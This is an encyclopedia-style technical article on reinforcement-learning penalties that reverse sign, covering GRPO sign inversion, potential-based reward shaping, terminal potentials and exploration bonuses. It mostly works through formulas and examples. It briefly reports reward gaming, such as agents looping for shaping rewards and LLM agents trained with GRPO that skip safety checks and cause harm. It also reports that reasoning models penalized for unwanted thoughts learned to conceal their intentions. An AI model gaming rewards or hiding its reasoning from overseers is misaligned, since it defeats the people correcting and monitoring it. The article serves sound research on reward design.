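# Safety penalties that can flip sign and reward the behavior they target

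## What it means for a penalty to change sign

In machine learning, a penalty is a term that a designer adds to a system's training signal to deter an unwanted behavior. Engineers penalize robots for jerky motion, driving programs for collisions and language models for rambling answers. The penalty should lower the score of the behavior it targets, but sometimes it raises that score or makes some other harm the highest-scoring option. The cause may be a formula that goes negative where its designer expected only positive numbers, the way rewards add up over a whole task, or a normalization step inside the learning algorithm.

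### Rewards, returns and losses

Most recorded cases come from reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a single number called a reward. Its policy maps each state to an action or to probabilities over actions. An episode is one run from start to finish, such as one game or one delivery.

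The return is the sum of an episode's rewards, with later rewards discounted. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes it as r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so finishing sooner gives the agent a slightly higher return. The goal of training is to find an optimal policy, one whose expected return no other policy beats.

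Many algorithms learn from a comparison of returns rather than from the return directly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) defines the advantage of an action as the expected return from taking it once and then following the current policy, minus the expected return from following the current policy throughout. Policy-gradient algorithms make an action more likely when its advantage is positive and less likely when it is negative. In practice, they have to estimate the expected return that is subtracted. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method for training language models, uses the average reward of several answers to the same prompt.

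Other systems are trained to minimize a loss instead of maximizing a reward. Designers can add extra objectives, called auxiliary losses, to the main loss. *RoadMamba* (2025), a paper on classifying road surfaces from images, gives the usual form: total loss = main loss + λ × the sum of the auxiliary losses, with λ = 0.3. A penalty therefore has a plus sign in a loss and a minus sign in a reward, and a programmer who switches between the two can easily get the sign wrong.

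A reward with a penalty usually has the form r − βc, where r is the task reward, c measures the target behavior (the behavior the designer wants to deter), and β > 0 is the penalty weight. The penalty term is −βc. For a walking robot, c might be the power its joints draw. The designer assumes that c is never negative and that it is larger for worse behavior. Both assumptions are about individual steps, so they don't determine what happens when penalties accumulate over an episode or how the learning algorithm processes them afterwards.

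### Three kinds of flip

Suppose a delivery robot earns 10 points for each parcel it brings to the door, and its designer wants to keep it under 2 meters per second. Take β = 1 and ignore discounting.

A *flip in the term* occurs when the penalty term itself is positive for some state, action or sample. For −βc, this happens when c is negative. Suppose the designer defines c as velocity minus 2, and the sensor reports reverse motion as negative velocity. A robot moving backwards at 3 meters per second then has c = −5 and, with β = 1, earns 5 points every second for speeding.

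A *flip in the return* occurs when the penalty, summed over an episode, gives the target behavior or another harm a higher return than the alternatives. Suppose the designer repairs c so that it never falls below zero, but the run begins on a long ramp where the brakes can only hold the robot to 3 meters per second. Twenty seconds at that speed adds a penalty of 20 points, so the delivery returns 10 − 20 = −10. If the robot instead releases the brakes and reaches 6 meters per second, an emergency cutoff ends the run one second later with a return of −4, so the more reckless descent has the higher return.

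A *flip in the update* occurs when the penalty is negative but the algorithm, after normalizing the rewards, reinforces the penalized behavior. Suppose the algorithm compares four runs of the same delivery, all above the speed limit, with total rewards of −8, −8, −8 and −4. The average is −7, so the last run has an advantage of +3, and the algorithm makes that run more likely even though it was speeding.

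Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CoRPO*, describe this last effect in GRPO and call it "sign inversion". A failed answer with a negative reward R gets a positive advantage whenever the group average is even lower (average < R < 0). They expect this early in training and on hard problems, where most attempts fail. It may not always be a fault, since a run at −4 is better than one at −8, and a learner may pass through smaller violations on its way to obeying the limit. It becomes a problem when the sample contains no clean run and the algorithm keeps reinforcing the mildest violation.

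Let J be a policy's expected return from the task reward alone and C its expected total of c, so that the policy earns J − βC. If the bad policy has the lower J, it can earn more overall only if its C is also lower, which means the penalty is smaller for the behavior it was meant to discourage. On the ramp, C is 4 for the reckless descent and 20 for the careful one. A larger penalty weight makes this worse, and the reckless descent's lead grows from 6 points at β = 1 to 22 at β = 2.

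### Why the sign of the term settles so little

It would be convenient if a designer could look for positive values of −βc and stop there. But a term can be positive and do no harm. Add 1 to every reward in a task that never ends, and the value of every state rises by the same 1/(1 − γ). No action gains on any other, so the best behavior stays the same. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, give the general name for this property, policy invariance: the set of optimal policies is the same with or without the added rewards. Potential-based shaping, which pays an agent for progress and charges it for losing ground, can have the property even though it is positive on many steps. (The constant bonus loses its neutrality once episodes can end, because a longer episode collects it more often.)

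A term that is never positive can also reward misconduct. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) describes such a case for a four-legged robot with an arm. The robot trains under Constraints as Terminations, which multiplies current and future reward by 1 − δ, where δ grows with the size of the worst constraint violation. If the reward includes an ordinary penalty on joint power, a violation shrinks that penalty along with everything else. A step with a task reward of 1 and a power penalty of 3 yields −2 when the robot respects its limits, −1 when a violation pushes δ to 0.5, and 0 when δ reaches 1 and the penalty vanishes.

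The coupling is natural because the constraints limit joint torque and velocity, and high torque and velocity also draw more power. But the factor 1 − δ shrinks the task reward as well as the penalties. By the algebra, a violation raises the robot's total reward only where the penalties outweigh the task reward over the steps it affects, and lowers it where the task reward is larger.

The designers replaced every penalty with a bounded reward, exp(−c/μ), where μ is a scaling constant. This reward is largest when c is zero and shrinks as c grows. Because every reward is non-negative, scaling by 1 − δ can only lower the return. Making the term positive everywhere removed the perverse incentive, although a search for positive values would have flagged the new term as a fault.

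### Penalties that are too weak, and penalties that the agent evades

A penalty that is too weak can look from the outside like one that has flipped sign, because in both cases the agent keeps doing what it should avoid. The two cases differ in C. Under a weak penalty, misconduct still accumulates the larger charge, but its extra task reward outweighs the difference. With ordinary returns, raising β far enough makes misconduct score lower than compliance.

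*ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) gives a four-state example with an exact threshold. In the deterministic version, every move has a reward of −1, the goal is two moves from the start, and an unsafe state that also ends the episode is one move away. If entering the unsafe state has the same −1 reward as any other move, the optimal policy enters it, because the return is −1 rather than the −2 for reaching the goal. Once the penalty for entering it exceeds 2, the optimal policy goes to the goal. The paper derives a general threshold for tasks of this type, equal to the gap between the largest and smallest reward, times the longest expected time to finish, divided by a measure of how far the agent's actions control the outcome. In this example, the threshold is 1 × 2 / 1 = 2.

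The two penalties in this example fail differently, however. The penalty on the unsafe state is too weak. The penalty of 1 per move has flipped sign in the return because it makes the unsafe ending attractive, and doubling it would double the threshold. A diagnosis therefore needs to specify which penalty it describes. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) reports a similar interaction in continuous time, where negative rewards inside the safe region can encourage failure and raise the minimum penalty needed to prevent it. That minimum can also grow exponentially with the time before failure, because discounting shrinks later penalties.

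Some published reward functions appear to have safety penalties that are far too weak. Knox and colleagues took nine reward functions from research on autonomous driving and used each to compare two trips, one in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway and one in which it stays parked. Seven of the nine gave the crash the higher return. The collision penalty probably had the right sign but was too small relative to the other rewards, and the comparison alone doesn't show a flip. Even under the most cautious of the nine, a driver who crashes about 2,000 times as often as a drunk American of 16 or 17 would have been acceptable, based on a rough estimate of the teenagers' crash rate.

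The obvious response is to raise β, but this has two limits. One is that a strong enough penalty can also flip, so that the agent gets a higher return by doing nothing. *RLVP* (2026) tested an extreme case in a controlled sweep, removing the reward for completing the task and keeping only the penalty. Task success fell to zero on every random seed. An agent that attempted nothing avoided the penalty and, in that setup, gave up no task reward. Knox and colleagues acknowledge a milder form of this problem for cars, where a heavy collision penalty may leave a learner stuck never moving. They suggest starting with a lighter penalty and increasing it as the driving improves.

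The other limit is that β may have almost no effect on learning. In *TAP*, Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained language-model agents on harmless requests in which a hidden hazard occasionally made direct action destructive. Checking first would almost always have prevented the damage and would have reduced reward only slightly. Training with GRPO made the agents less safe. On one benchmark, Qwen3-8B caused harm in 31.2% of hazardous episodes before training and 86.3% after. Most hazardous episodes still ended in a violation when the negative rewards were multiplied by 4 or 8.

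Standardization explains much of this. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and then divides by the group's standard deviation. In a group of five runs where four earn 0 and one earns −P, the standardized scores are +0.5 for each of the four and −2 for the violation, whether P is 10 or 80. Groups in which no hazard appears have no violation to penalize, and they keep pushing the agent away from the check because it lowers reward. The violating run still gets a negative score, so the penalty is weak, but its sign has not flipped in the update. Because the designer cannot strengthen the penalty by raising β, doing so is a poor way to tell a weak penalty from a flipped one when the algorithm standardizes rewards.

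An agent can also evade a correctly signed penalty by hiding the behavior. According to The Decoder, OpenAI researchers found that punishing reasoning models for unwanted thoughts taught them to conceal their intentions. This is a different problem from a sign change because the failure is in detecting the behavior.

### The order of the mechanisms

Potential-based shaping comes first, because its theory identifies positive values that do no harm, followed by the ways discounting and episode endings can undo that guarantee. Next are penalties that reward an agent for ending the episode or doing nothing, and then side-effect penalties, which measure an agent's impact against a baseline state. The next two topics come from language-model training. The first is the KL penalty, which is meant to keep a model close to a reference model. A coding error reversed this penalty during OpenAI's 2019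 work on GPT-2. The second covers length penalties, scores for individual reasoning steps and comparison within a group. Constraint multipliers, repetition penalties and adversarial losses follow, and the final topic is checks that can find a wrong sign before or during training.

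## When a positive shaping reward is harmless

Reward shaping adds an extra reward to the task reward to guide an agent before it first succeeds. The theory that separates sound shaping rewards from broken ones grew out of cases such as a simulated bicycle that rode in circles.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded it for riding toward the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. They report that the agent circled the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 meters (quoted in Klassen, 2016, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*). Each lap earned more reward because part of every circle heads toward the goal.

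The other standard example is a soccer robot that is rewarded for scoring goals. Its designer adds a reward for touching the ball, since a player without the ball can't score. The touches add up to more than a goal is worth, so the robot keeps tapping the ball instead of scoring. This example is usually told as an anecdote without training details, so the bicycle is better evidence.

Klassen's lecture slides reduce the bicycle to a row of four positions. Each move along the row gives a reward of −1, the move from the fourth position into the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. Riding straight from the first position to the goal returns −3 + 100 = 97. Adding 3 to the reward for every move to the right raises this to 106, but one step right and one step back now returns 2 − 1 = +1, so the agent gains by putting off the goal forever. Subtracting 3 from the reward for every move to the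 left as well fixes this. A detour of one step each way then returns −2, as it did before shaping, and every route from the first position to the goal gains exactly 9 from the shaping.

### The theorem and its proof

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a general rule. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds to the reward for each move from s to s′ the term

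F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

In the row of four positions, γ is 1 and the potentials are 0, 3, 6 and 9. A high potential marks a state the designer thinks is promising.

The proof is a cancellation. Along a path s₀, s₁, s₂, … the discounted shaping rewards are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it. The second also adds γ²Φ(s₂), which the third subtracts, and so on. After n steps, only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) remains. If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to zero, so the total is −Φ(s₀) on every infinite path from s₀, whatever the agent does.

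Let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following some fixed policy. Every path that starts in s collects −Φ(s) in shaping rewards, whatever the first action, so the shaped value is Q(s, a) − Φ(s). This holds for every policy, including the best one, and therefore

Q*_shaped(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − Φ(s).

The subtracted number depends on the state but not on the action, so the optimal policies stay the same. If turning left was worth 2 more than turning right in some state, it is still worth 2 more.

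Klassen gives a second proof through the Bellman equation, which defines the value of an action as its reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides and rearranging gives the Bellman equation of the shaped task, with Q* − Φ as its solution. He also notes that near-optimal policies stay near-optimal. A policy that falls 0.1 short of the best return in the shaped task also falls 0.1 short in the original. Exact advantages don't change either, since subtracting the state's value from the action's value cancels Φ(s).

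The cancellation requires an infinite path or a suitable potential at the end of an episode, and the shaping term and the return must use the same γ.

### Why no other form is safe everywhere

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that every other added reward makes a suboptimal policy look best in some task. Such a reward may be harmless in other tasks, but a designer can't guarantee that without assuming something more about the task. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number is harmless too, but it adds no guidance.

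If a shaping reward F cannot be written as γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), there is a task in which it reverses the order of two paths. To see why, suppose that all possible paths from each state s collected the same shaping total, −Φ(s). Splitting off the first step gives −Φ(s) = F + γ(−Φ(s′)), which rearranges to F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). So if F does not have this form, two paths from some state must collect different totals. Consider a task that allows both paths and whose task reward is −F/2. The path with the larger shaping total has the lower return without shaping but the higher return with it, because the reward becomes −F/2 + F = F/2.

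A designer who knows the task can rule such cases out. In a one-way version of the row, where the bicycle can't turn back, the uncharged bonus of 3 per move is harmless because every route collects it three times. Potential-based shaping is attractive in practice because it doesn't require this knowledge. The designer can be wrong about the terrain, the obstacles and even the usefulness of the hint without changing which policy is best.

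### Loops can earn a positive reward

The theorem rules out a policy that raises its return by looping. A common explanation is that a loop earns nothing. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, writes more carefully that no cycle yields a net benefit. Even that needs some interpretation, because steps around a cycle can have positive shaping rewards, as Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in a survey, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*.

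The loop's own total can be positive as well. By the cancellation above, a loop of n steps from s back to s earns

γⁿΦ(s) − Φ(s) = −(1 − γⁿ)Φ(s).

The shaping reward for staying in state s is γΦ(s) − Φ(s), which is zero when γ is 1 or Φ(s) is 0. With discounting, it has the opposite sign to any nonzero Φ(s). If Φ(s) = −100 and γ = 0.99, an agent that stays in s earns 0.99 × (−100) + 100 = +1 on every step, which looks like a reward for doing nothing. Over an infinite stay, the discounted sum of these rewards is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The table compares staying with other paths from the same state.

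| Path from a state with Φ = −100 | Shaping reward up to and including the first move | Discounted shaping reward afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay forever | none (no move) | 100, at +1 a step | 100 |
| Move at once to a state with Φ = 0 and stay | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Move at once to a state with Φ = −50 and stay | 50.5 | 49.5 | 100 |
| Wait 10 steps, then move to a state with Φ = 0 and stay | 9.56 + 90.44 | 0 | 100 |

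Waiting gains the agent nothing, because it could have had the same 100 by leaving. Any loss from waiting in the original task remains. If leaving earns a one-time task reward of 10, a delay of ten steps cuts that reward's discounted value to 9.04, with or without the shaping.

If every state has a potential of −100, the shaping term is +1 everywhere. The constant bonus that leaves behavior unchanged in a never-ending task is therefore a case of potential-based shaping.

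Negative potentials are a natural choice in practice. In one of the 1999 experiments, as Klassen describes it, an agent crosses a grid in which each move succeeds with probability 0.8, and the potential is minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. The experiment used no discounting, so the shaping rewards around any loop summed to zero. With γ = 0.99, an agent 20 squares from the goal would have a potential of −25 and would earn 0.25 for every step it spent pushing against a wall. An engineer who found that in a training log might reasonably suspect a sign error, but the positive shaping term does not give the agent a higher return for pushing against the wall.

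The opposite extreme is a potential that makes the combined task and shaping reward a pure penalty. *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning* (Zou, Ren and colleagues, 2019) sets Φ(s) to the best achievable return from s. The combined reward then has an expected value of zero for an optimal action and less than zero for any other. In the row of four positions, the potentials would be 97, 98, 99 and 100. Every move to the right would earn −1 + 1 = 0 and every move to the left would earn −2, so the agent could recognize a mistake from a single reward. The designer would have to know the solution already to set this potential exactly, so Zou and colleagues learn an approximation from related tasks.

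### A penalty with this guarantee deters nothing in the end

Policy invariance keeps a shaping hint from changing the optimal policy, but it does the same to a shaping penalty meant as a deterrent. Suppose a designer wants a household robot to keep off a rug and gives the rug a potential of −50, with 0 everywhere else and γ = 0.99. Stepping onto the rug earns −49.5. Stepping off one move later earns +50, worth 49.5 after discounting. The two rewards cancel, so if the shortest route to the kitchen crosses the rug, the optimal policy still takes it. They would also cancel if the potential were −5,000.

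The penalty may steer the robot around the rug for a while during training, before the robot learns that a later reward cancels the penalty. A designer who wants the trained robot to avoid the rug must use a term that changes the optimal policy, so the theorem's guarantee no longer applies. Most safety penalties are terms of this kind. When one of them takes a positive value, that value needs its own explanation, because nothing cancels it.

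### Shaping as a starting guess

Wiewiora's paper explains why a positive shaping reward can be harmless by looking at how the agent learns. The agent uses Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated returns for each action in each state. After every step, the algorithm moves one entry part of the way toward a target, which is the reward it received plus the discounted best estimate for the next state. The size of the correction depends on the gap between the entry and the target, called the error.

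Wiewiora compares a learner that receives shaping rewards with one that does not but starts with Φ(s) already added to every estimate in state s. Write Q for the current table of the shaped learner. Its error after a step with task reward r is

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a).

The other learner's error is

r + γ max[Q(s′, ·) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)].

Φ(s′) is the same for all actions in s′, so it can be moved outside the maximum, and the two errors are equal. Given the same experiences, the two tables therefore continue to differ by exactly Φ(s). They also lead to the same behavior as long as the learner chooses actions based only on the differences between its estimates within a state, as the greedy rule and the two most popular exploration rules do.

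The bonus of +1 for every idle step thus has the same effect as initially guessing that the state is worth −100. Experience eventually corrects a bad guess, but early learning can be very slow. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the usefulness of shaping to how well it fits the initial estimates and the task rewards. Wiewiora extends the equivalence to Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning, and to similar methods. Bahrpeyma cautions against assuming that the equivalence holds for neural networks, where correcting one estimate also changes others.

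### Potentials that change during training

A designer may want to improve the potential during training. Earlier proofs assumed that a state's potential never changes, but *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2012) removed that assumption. The shaping reward becomes γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s), where the old state's potential is taken when the agent leaves it and the new state's potential when the agent arrives. The next step uses that same arrival value as its departure value, so the terms cancel as before.

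Suppose an agent waits in a state whose potential rises from 0 to 10 during one step, with γ = 0.99. The shaping reward for that step is 9.9. Each later step of waiting gives a shaping reward of −0.1, and these rewards sum to −9.9 after discounting. The total is 0, which is minus the original potential.

Algorithms that store past steps and learn from them repeatedly can get the timing wrong. Bahrpeyma describes an error in which the program recomputes the arrival potential of a stored step but leaves the departure potential at its old value. In the example, a step of standing still would keep a shaping reward of +9.9 every time the algorithm reused it. The reward would be 0 if both values came from the old potential and −0.1 if both came from the new one. Recomputing both values with the current potential avoids the mismatch. The learner then faces a series of ordinary shaped tasks with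 the same optimal policies, although the theorem doesn't show that learning remains stable as the rewards shift.

In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) recompute stored rewards in this second way. They show pairs of images from a robot's environment to a small vision language model, which takes both images and text, and ask it which image is closer to the goal. A second model learns a score from the answers, and that score, scaled to between 0 and 0.9, becomes the potential. An earlier method used such a score directly as the reward, so a wrong answer could change the task itself. With the score as a potential instead, a wrong answer should only slow the robot's learning. Müller and Kudenko report faster learning on two sets of simulated manipulation tasks, even with inaccurate answers.

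The guarantee weakens when the potential depends on the learner, for example on its current value estimates. Bahrpeyma argues that policy invariance then holds only for an enlarged problem whose state includes the learner's internal condition, and that one should not claim it for the original task. The survey also summarizes a result by Lidayan and colleagues (2025) that comes close to this guarantee. If the potential is bounded and only rises over training, the learned policy's return eventually comes within any chosen margin of the best return.

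### Advice about actions

When the hint concerns an action rather than a state, such as "turn right here", the potential can depend on both the state and the action. The shaping reward then becomes γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a), where a′ is the next action. The intermediate terms still cancel, but they leave −Φ(s, a), which differs between actions.

Suppose going left is worth 10 and going right 9, and an adviser who favors left gives it a potential of 3 and right a potential of 0. The shaped values are 7 (10 − 3) for left and 9 (9 − 0) for right, so an agent that picks the larger value goes right, against the advice. To choose correctly, the agent must add each potential back before comparing.

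Dynamic potential-based advice, a method from 2015, accepts any reward an expert gives and learns a potential from it during training. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) showed that the leftover bias at any moment is the current potential. The method's designers had reasoned that the bias equals the potential's initial value, which is correct only for the first step, so they expected that starting the potential at zero would leave nothing to add back.

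They tested the method on a two-by-two grid, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, γ = 0.3, and an expert who gave +1 for every step away from the goal. Over 50 runs the agent failed to settle on the optimal policy, and more exploration did not help. A likely reason is that the method learns Φ so that Φ(s, a) approaches γΦ(s′, a′) minus the expert's reward. Once it gets there, the shaping reward γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) equals the expert's reward. An agent next to the goal can then step away for +1, step back for nothing and repeat, for a discounted return of 1/(1 − 0.3²) ≈ 1.10, which is more than the 1 it gets for finishing. Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle had the same problem, but here it occurs even though every shaping reward has the form of a potential difference.

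Adding back the current potential restored the optimal policy. But with good advice, the corrected agent learned more slowly than an agent with no advice, because the potential had changed since it shaped the agent's earlier rewards. Behboudian and colleagues instead proposed policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), which leaves the reward unchanged and biases the choice of actions toward the advice, reducing the bias to zero over training. PIES found the optimal policy under bad advice and sped up learning under good advice. The comparison somewhat favors PIES, because they tuned the rate of reduction separately for good and bad advice, which a user who doesn't know whether the advice is good can't do. The best rate was ten times slower for good advice.

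### Safe rewards outside the potential form

Exploration bonuses, which reward an agent for reaching unfamiliar states, are a harder case because they depend on everything the agent has seen so far and are not potential differences. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very rare rewards, an agent needs such a bonus to make progress, but the bonus also leads it to seek out risky encounters with the game's skulls.

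One way to make a bonus safe is to subtract it later. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, tried subtracting all the bonuses at the end of the episode, and the agent never scored a point. To cancel an early bonus, the final subtraction has to offset all the discounting in between, so it grows exponentially with episode length. With γ = 0.99 and 1,000 steps, a bonus of 1 on the first step requires subtracting about 23,000 on the last. The theorem's guarantee about optimal policies still held, but the agent could not learn from such rewards. PIES, which phases the bonus out, did well at first and then got worse as the bonus shrank.

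Forbes and colleagues instead correct the bonus only where it would change a decision. Their method, ADOPS, estimates future task reward and future bonus separately. Suppose that from some state, the current policy has an expected task return of 5 and an expected bonus of 1, while a particular action has an expected task return of 4 and an expected bonus of 3. The action is worse for the task but has a higher total, 7 rather than 6. ADOPS cuts the action's bonus by slightly more than 1, so that its total is lower too. When an action is at least as good for the task but has a lower total, ADOPS raises its bonus to make up the difference.

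Forbes and colleagues also prove that some rewards of this kind preserve the optimal policies without being potential differences like those in earlier methods. This is consistent with the 1999 converse, which concerns a designer who knows nothing about the task, because ADOPS uses running estimates of the task's own values. In 20 runs per version, all three versions of ADOPS ended with higher scores than PIES and also beat the methods that subtract the bonus later. One version beat the uncorrected bonus by a statistically significant margin (p = 0.038).

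That version starts with the raw bonus and gradually introduces the correction, because the value estimates are poor early in training. The proof assumes that these estimates are accurate and that training has settled on a policy that no single change of action would improve. Until both conditions hold, the agent can still learn to pursue the bonus at the expense of the task.

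## How discounting and episode ends turn shaping into a subsidy

The cancellation behind the shaping theorem applies to the total over a whole path. A learning algorithm updates its estimates one step at a time, usually long before the path ends, so individual shaping rewards can distort those estimates even when their total is harmless. The total can also be harmful when an episode ends in a state with a nonzero potential, or when the shaping term and the learner use different discount factors.

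### Paying for small steps backwards

Suppose an agent leaves a state s with a negative potential for a state that is worse by δ, so that Φ(s′) = Φ(s) − δ. The shaping reward is

γ(Φ(s) − δ) − Φ(s) = (1 − γ)|Φ(s)| − γδ,

which is positive whenever

δ < ((1 − γ)/γ)|Φ(s)|.

When Φ(s) = −100 and γ = 0.99, the potential can fall by about 1.01 before the shaping reward turns negative. A move from −100 to −101 therefore earns 0.99 × (−101) + 100 = +0.01, even though it takes the agent further from the goal.

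Müller and Kudenko start from the same condition, but their paper prints the final inequality reversed. With a negative potential, the problem of wrong signs is worst far from the goal, where an untrained agent spends most of its time, because the limit grows with |Φ(s)|. Their text instead places the wrong signs near the goal, where the potential is close to zero. A positive potential penalizes improvements smaller than ((1 − γ)/γ)Φ(s). At a potential of 100, a step up to 101 gives a shaping reward of −0.01.

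None of this changes the optimal policy, but it does affect the first updates of Q-learning. If every estimate starts at the same value Q₀, the first try of an action raises its estimate if and only if the task reward plus the shaping reward exceeds (1 − γ)Q₀. With Q₀ = 0 and no task reward, a positive shaping reward raises the estimate and a negative one lowers it. An agent at −100 that first tries the step to −101 will therefore rate that step slightly above the actions it hasn't tried. A greedy agent then repeats it, even though a step to −99 would earn 1.99. It finds the better step only through a random exploratory move, or after later experience lowers the first estimate.

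Shaping can fail in this way even when the potential is set to the best achievable return, which in principle exposes every mistake immediately. Müller and Kudenko tested this potential on a 25-by-25 grid. When all estimates started at 0, the agent learned quickly, though its performance took longer to settle. When they all started at 1 or at −1, it had not converged after 100,000 steps. If the estimates start too high, every action turns out worse than estimated, and the agent has to try them all, perhaps many times. If they start too low, a mediocre action that the agent happens to try early gets a higher estimate than the untried ones.

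Their remedy for the small steps is an exponential potential. They scale Φ to lie between 0 and 1 and use B^Φ in its place, with a base B of 32. An improvement of δ then earns

B^Φ(s) × (γB^δ − 1),

and the sign of this no longer depends on Φ(s). It is positive when δ exceeds ln(1/γ)/ln B, which is about 0.015 for γ = 0.95. On a 25-by-25 grid, 48 moves separate opposite corners, so one step toward the goal is an improvement of 1/48, or 0.021, and always earns a positive reward. With the plain potential, steps toward the goal would start to earn negative rewards about 40% of the way there. Müller and Kudenko used the exponential form throughout their main experiments, so the results don't show how much it helps by itself.

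### What a terminal potential pays for

When an episode ends after N steps, the cancellation leaves γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). The first term depends on where and when the agent stops, and it works like an extra task reward of Φ(s_N) for ending in s_N.

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two terminal states. The first has a task reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the second has a task reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. Apart from the −Φ(s) term that both share, the last step earns 100 + 10γ at the first and 1,000γ at the second. The worse ending has the higher return for every γ above 10/99, or about 0.1. At γ = 0.99, it earns 990, compared with 109.9 for the better ending.

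The extra reward can also outweigh a penalty. Grześ considers a two-step game in which two agents can reach outcomes worth +10, +9 or −10. Giving the −10 outcome a large enough potential, and every other state a potential of zero, creates a new equilibrium in which both agents head for that outcome. Without discounting, a potential of 30 would raise its return from −10 to +20.

Giving all terminal states the same nonzero potential still distorts the agent's incentives unless γ is 1. Suppose every ending has a potential of −100 and γ is 0.99. Ending after 10 steps lowers the return by 90.4, while ending after 100 steps lowers it by 36.6, so the agent gains by delaying the goal. If every ending had a potential of +100, the agent would gain by stopping as soon as possible, wherever it was.

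Grześ's solution is to set the potential to zero in whatever state an episode ends. Leaving out the shaping reward on the last step, as Grześ had proposed in earlier work, fails because the sum then stops at γᴺ⁻¹Φ(s_N₋₁), so the state before the last gets the same extra reward.

The rule also applies when a program stops an episode at a step limit. The state where time runs out needs a potential of zero at that step, but it can keep its usual potential when the agent passes through it earlier. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes this as a time-dependent potential. Some learners treat the limit as an interruption and add an estimate of the remaining return. For them the usual potential is correct, because the estimate already includes the matching −Φ(s_N). Bahrpeyma warns that a designer who learns the potential from data must set the final potential to zero explicitly,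 since training doesn't guarantee it.

Some designers give up the guarantee on purpose. In a task whose only reward is at the goal, setting terminal potentials to zero gives every episode that misses the goal the same return, however close it came. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) keeps nonzero terminal potentials so that shaping can have a stronger effect on learning speed, although this may change the optimal policy.

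### A correct ending can still look like a bonus

When the terminal potential is zero, the shaping reward for the last step is −Φ(s). If Φ(s) is negative, this shaping reward is positive however the episode ends, even if the ending is fatal.

*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) calculates the effect for an agent that must reach a goal without stepping into lava. The potential is minus the straight-line distance to the goal, divided by the starting distance (about 8.5 squares). At half the starting distance, stepping into lava earns a shaping reward of 0.5, while the best step toward the goal earns about 0.12. The discounted shaping rewards over an episode add up to the same total whether the agent dies or reaches the goal. Only the task reward separates the two outcomes, and an agent that has never reached the goal has not yet seen that difference.

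Adding 1 to every nonterminal potential changes the shaping reward for stepping into lava from a bonus to a penalty of 0.5, while the step toward the goal still earns about 0.11. Neither potential changes the optimal policy, but the original one makes lava look attractive to an agent that has just started learning.

The problem can also arise when software computes the potentials. *Reward Machines* (2020) describes a task in which an agent must fetch coffee without breaking any decorations. A reward machine is a small diagram of the task's stages. An algorithm derives a potential for each stage, using γ = 0.9 in this example. Breaking a decoration ends the episode and earns a shaping reward of 0.9 if the agent doesn't have the coffee yet, or 1.0 if it does. Steps that make no progress earn 0.09 or 0.1. The designer can't fix this by giving the bad endings a lower potential, because the guarantee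 requires all terminal states to have the same potential.

Müller and Kudenko derive a range of potentials that avoids the problem. If reaching the goal earns 1, every other task reward is 0 and all estimates start at 0, each nonterminal potential should lie between 0 and 1. If the potential is below 0, any ending looks good to the agent at first. The step that reaches the goal earns 1 − Φ(s), so a potential above 1 makes even the goal look bad. In their later work with vision language models, they kept the potential below 0.9 so that reaching the goal would still earn more than 0.1.

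No such range exists when the goal step gives no more reward than any other step, as in a task where every step gives −1. For these tasks, Müller and Kudenko propose adding b/(γ − 1) to every nonterminal potential, which adds b to every shaping reward except the last. They recommend the bias b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r, where r is the usual reward per step, because it cancels the influence of both the step reward and the initial estimates.

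They tested the shift on a square grid with the start and goal in opposite corners, a limit of 250 steps per episode and γ = 0.95. One version of the task gave a reward of 1 at the goal and nothing elsewhere, and the other gave −1 per step. For each version, they tried initial estimates of −1, 0 and 1 with several biases, with five training runs of 250,000 steps for each combination. When the only reward was at the goal, the agent learned the optimal policy only under the recommended bias.

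With a penalty for each step, the recommended bias was again the best choice, but some runs never learned the task. Those runs kept returning to a square where the step limit had ended an earlier episode. The other runs found the optimal policy very quickly.

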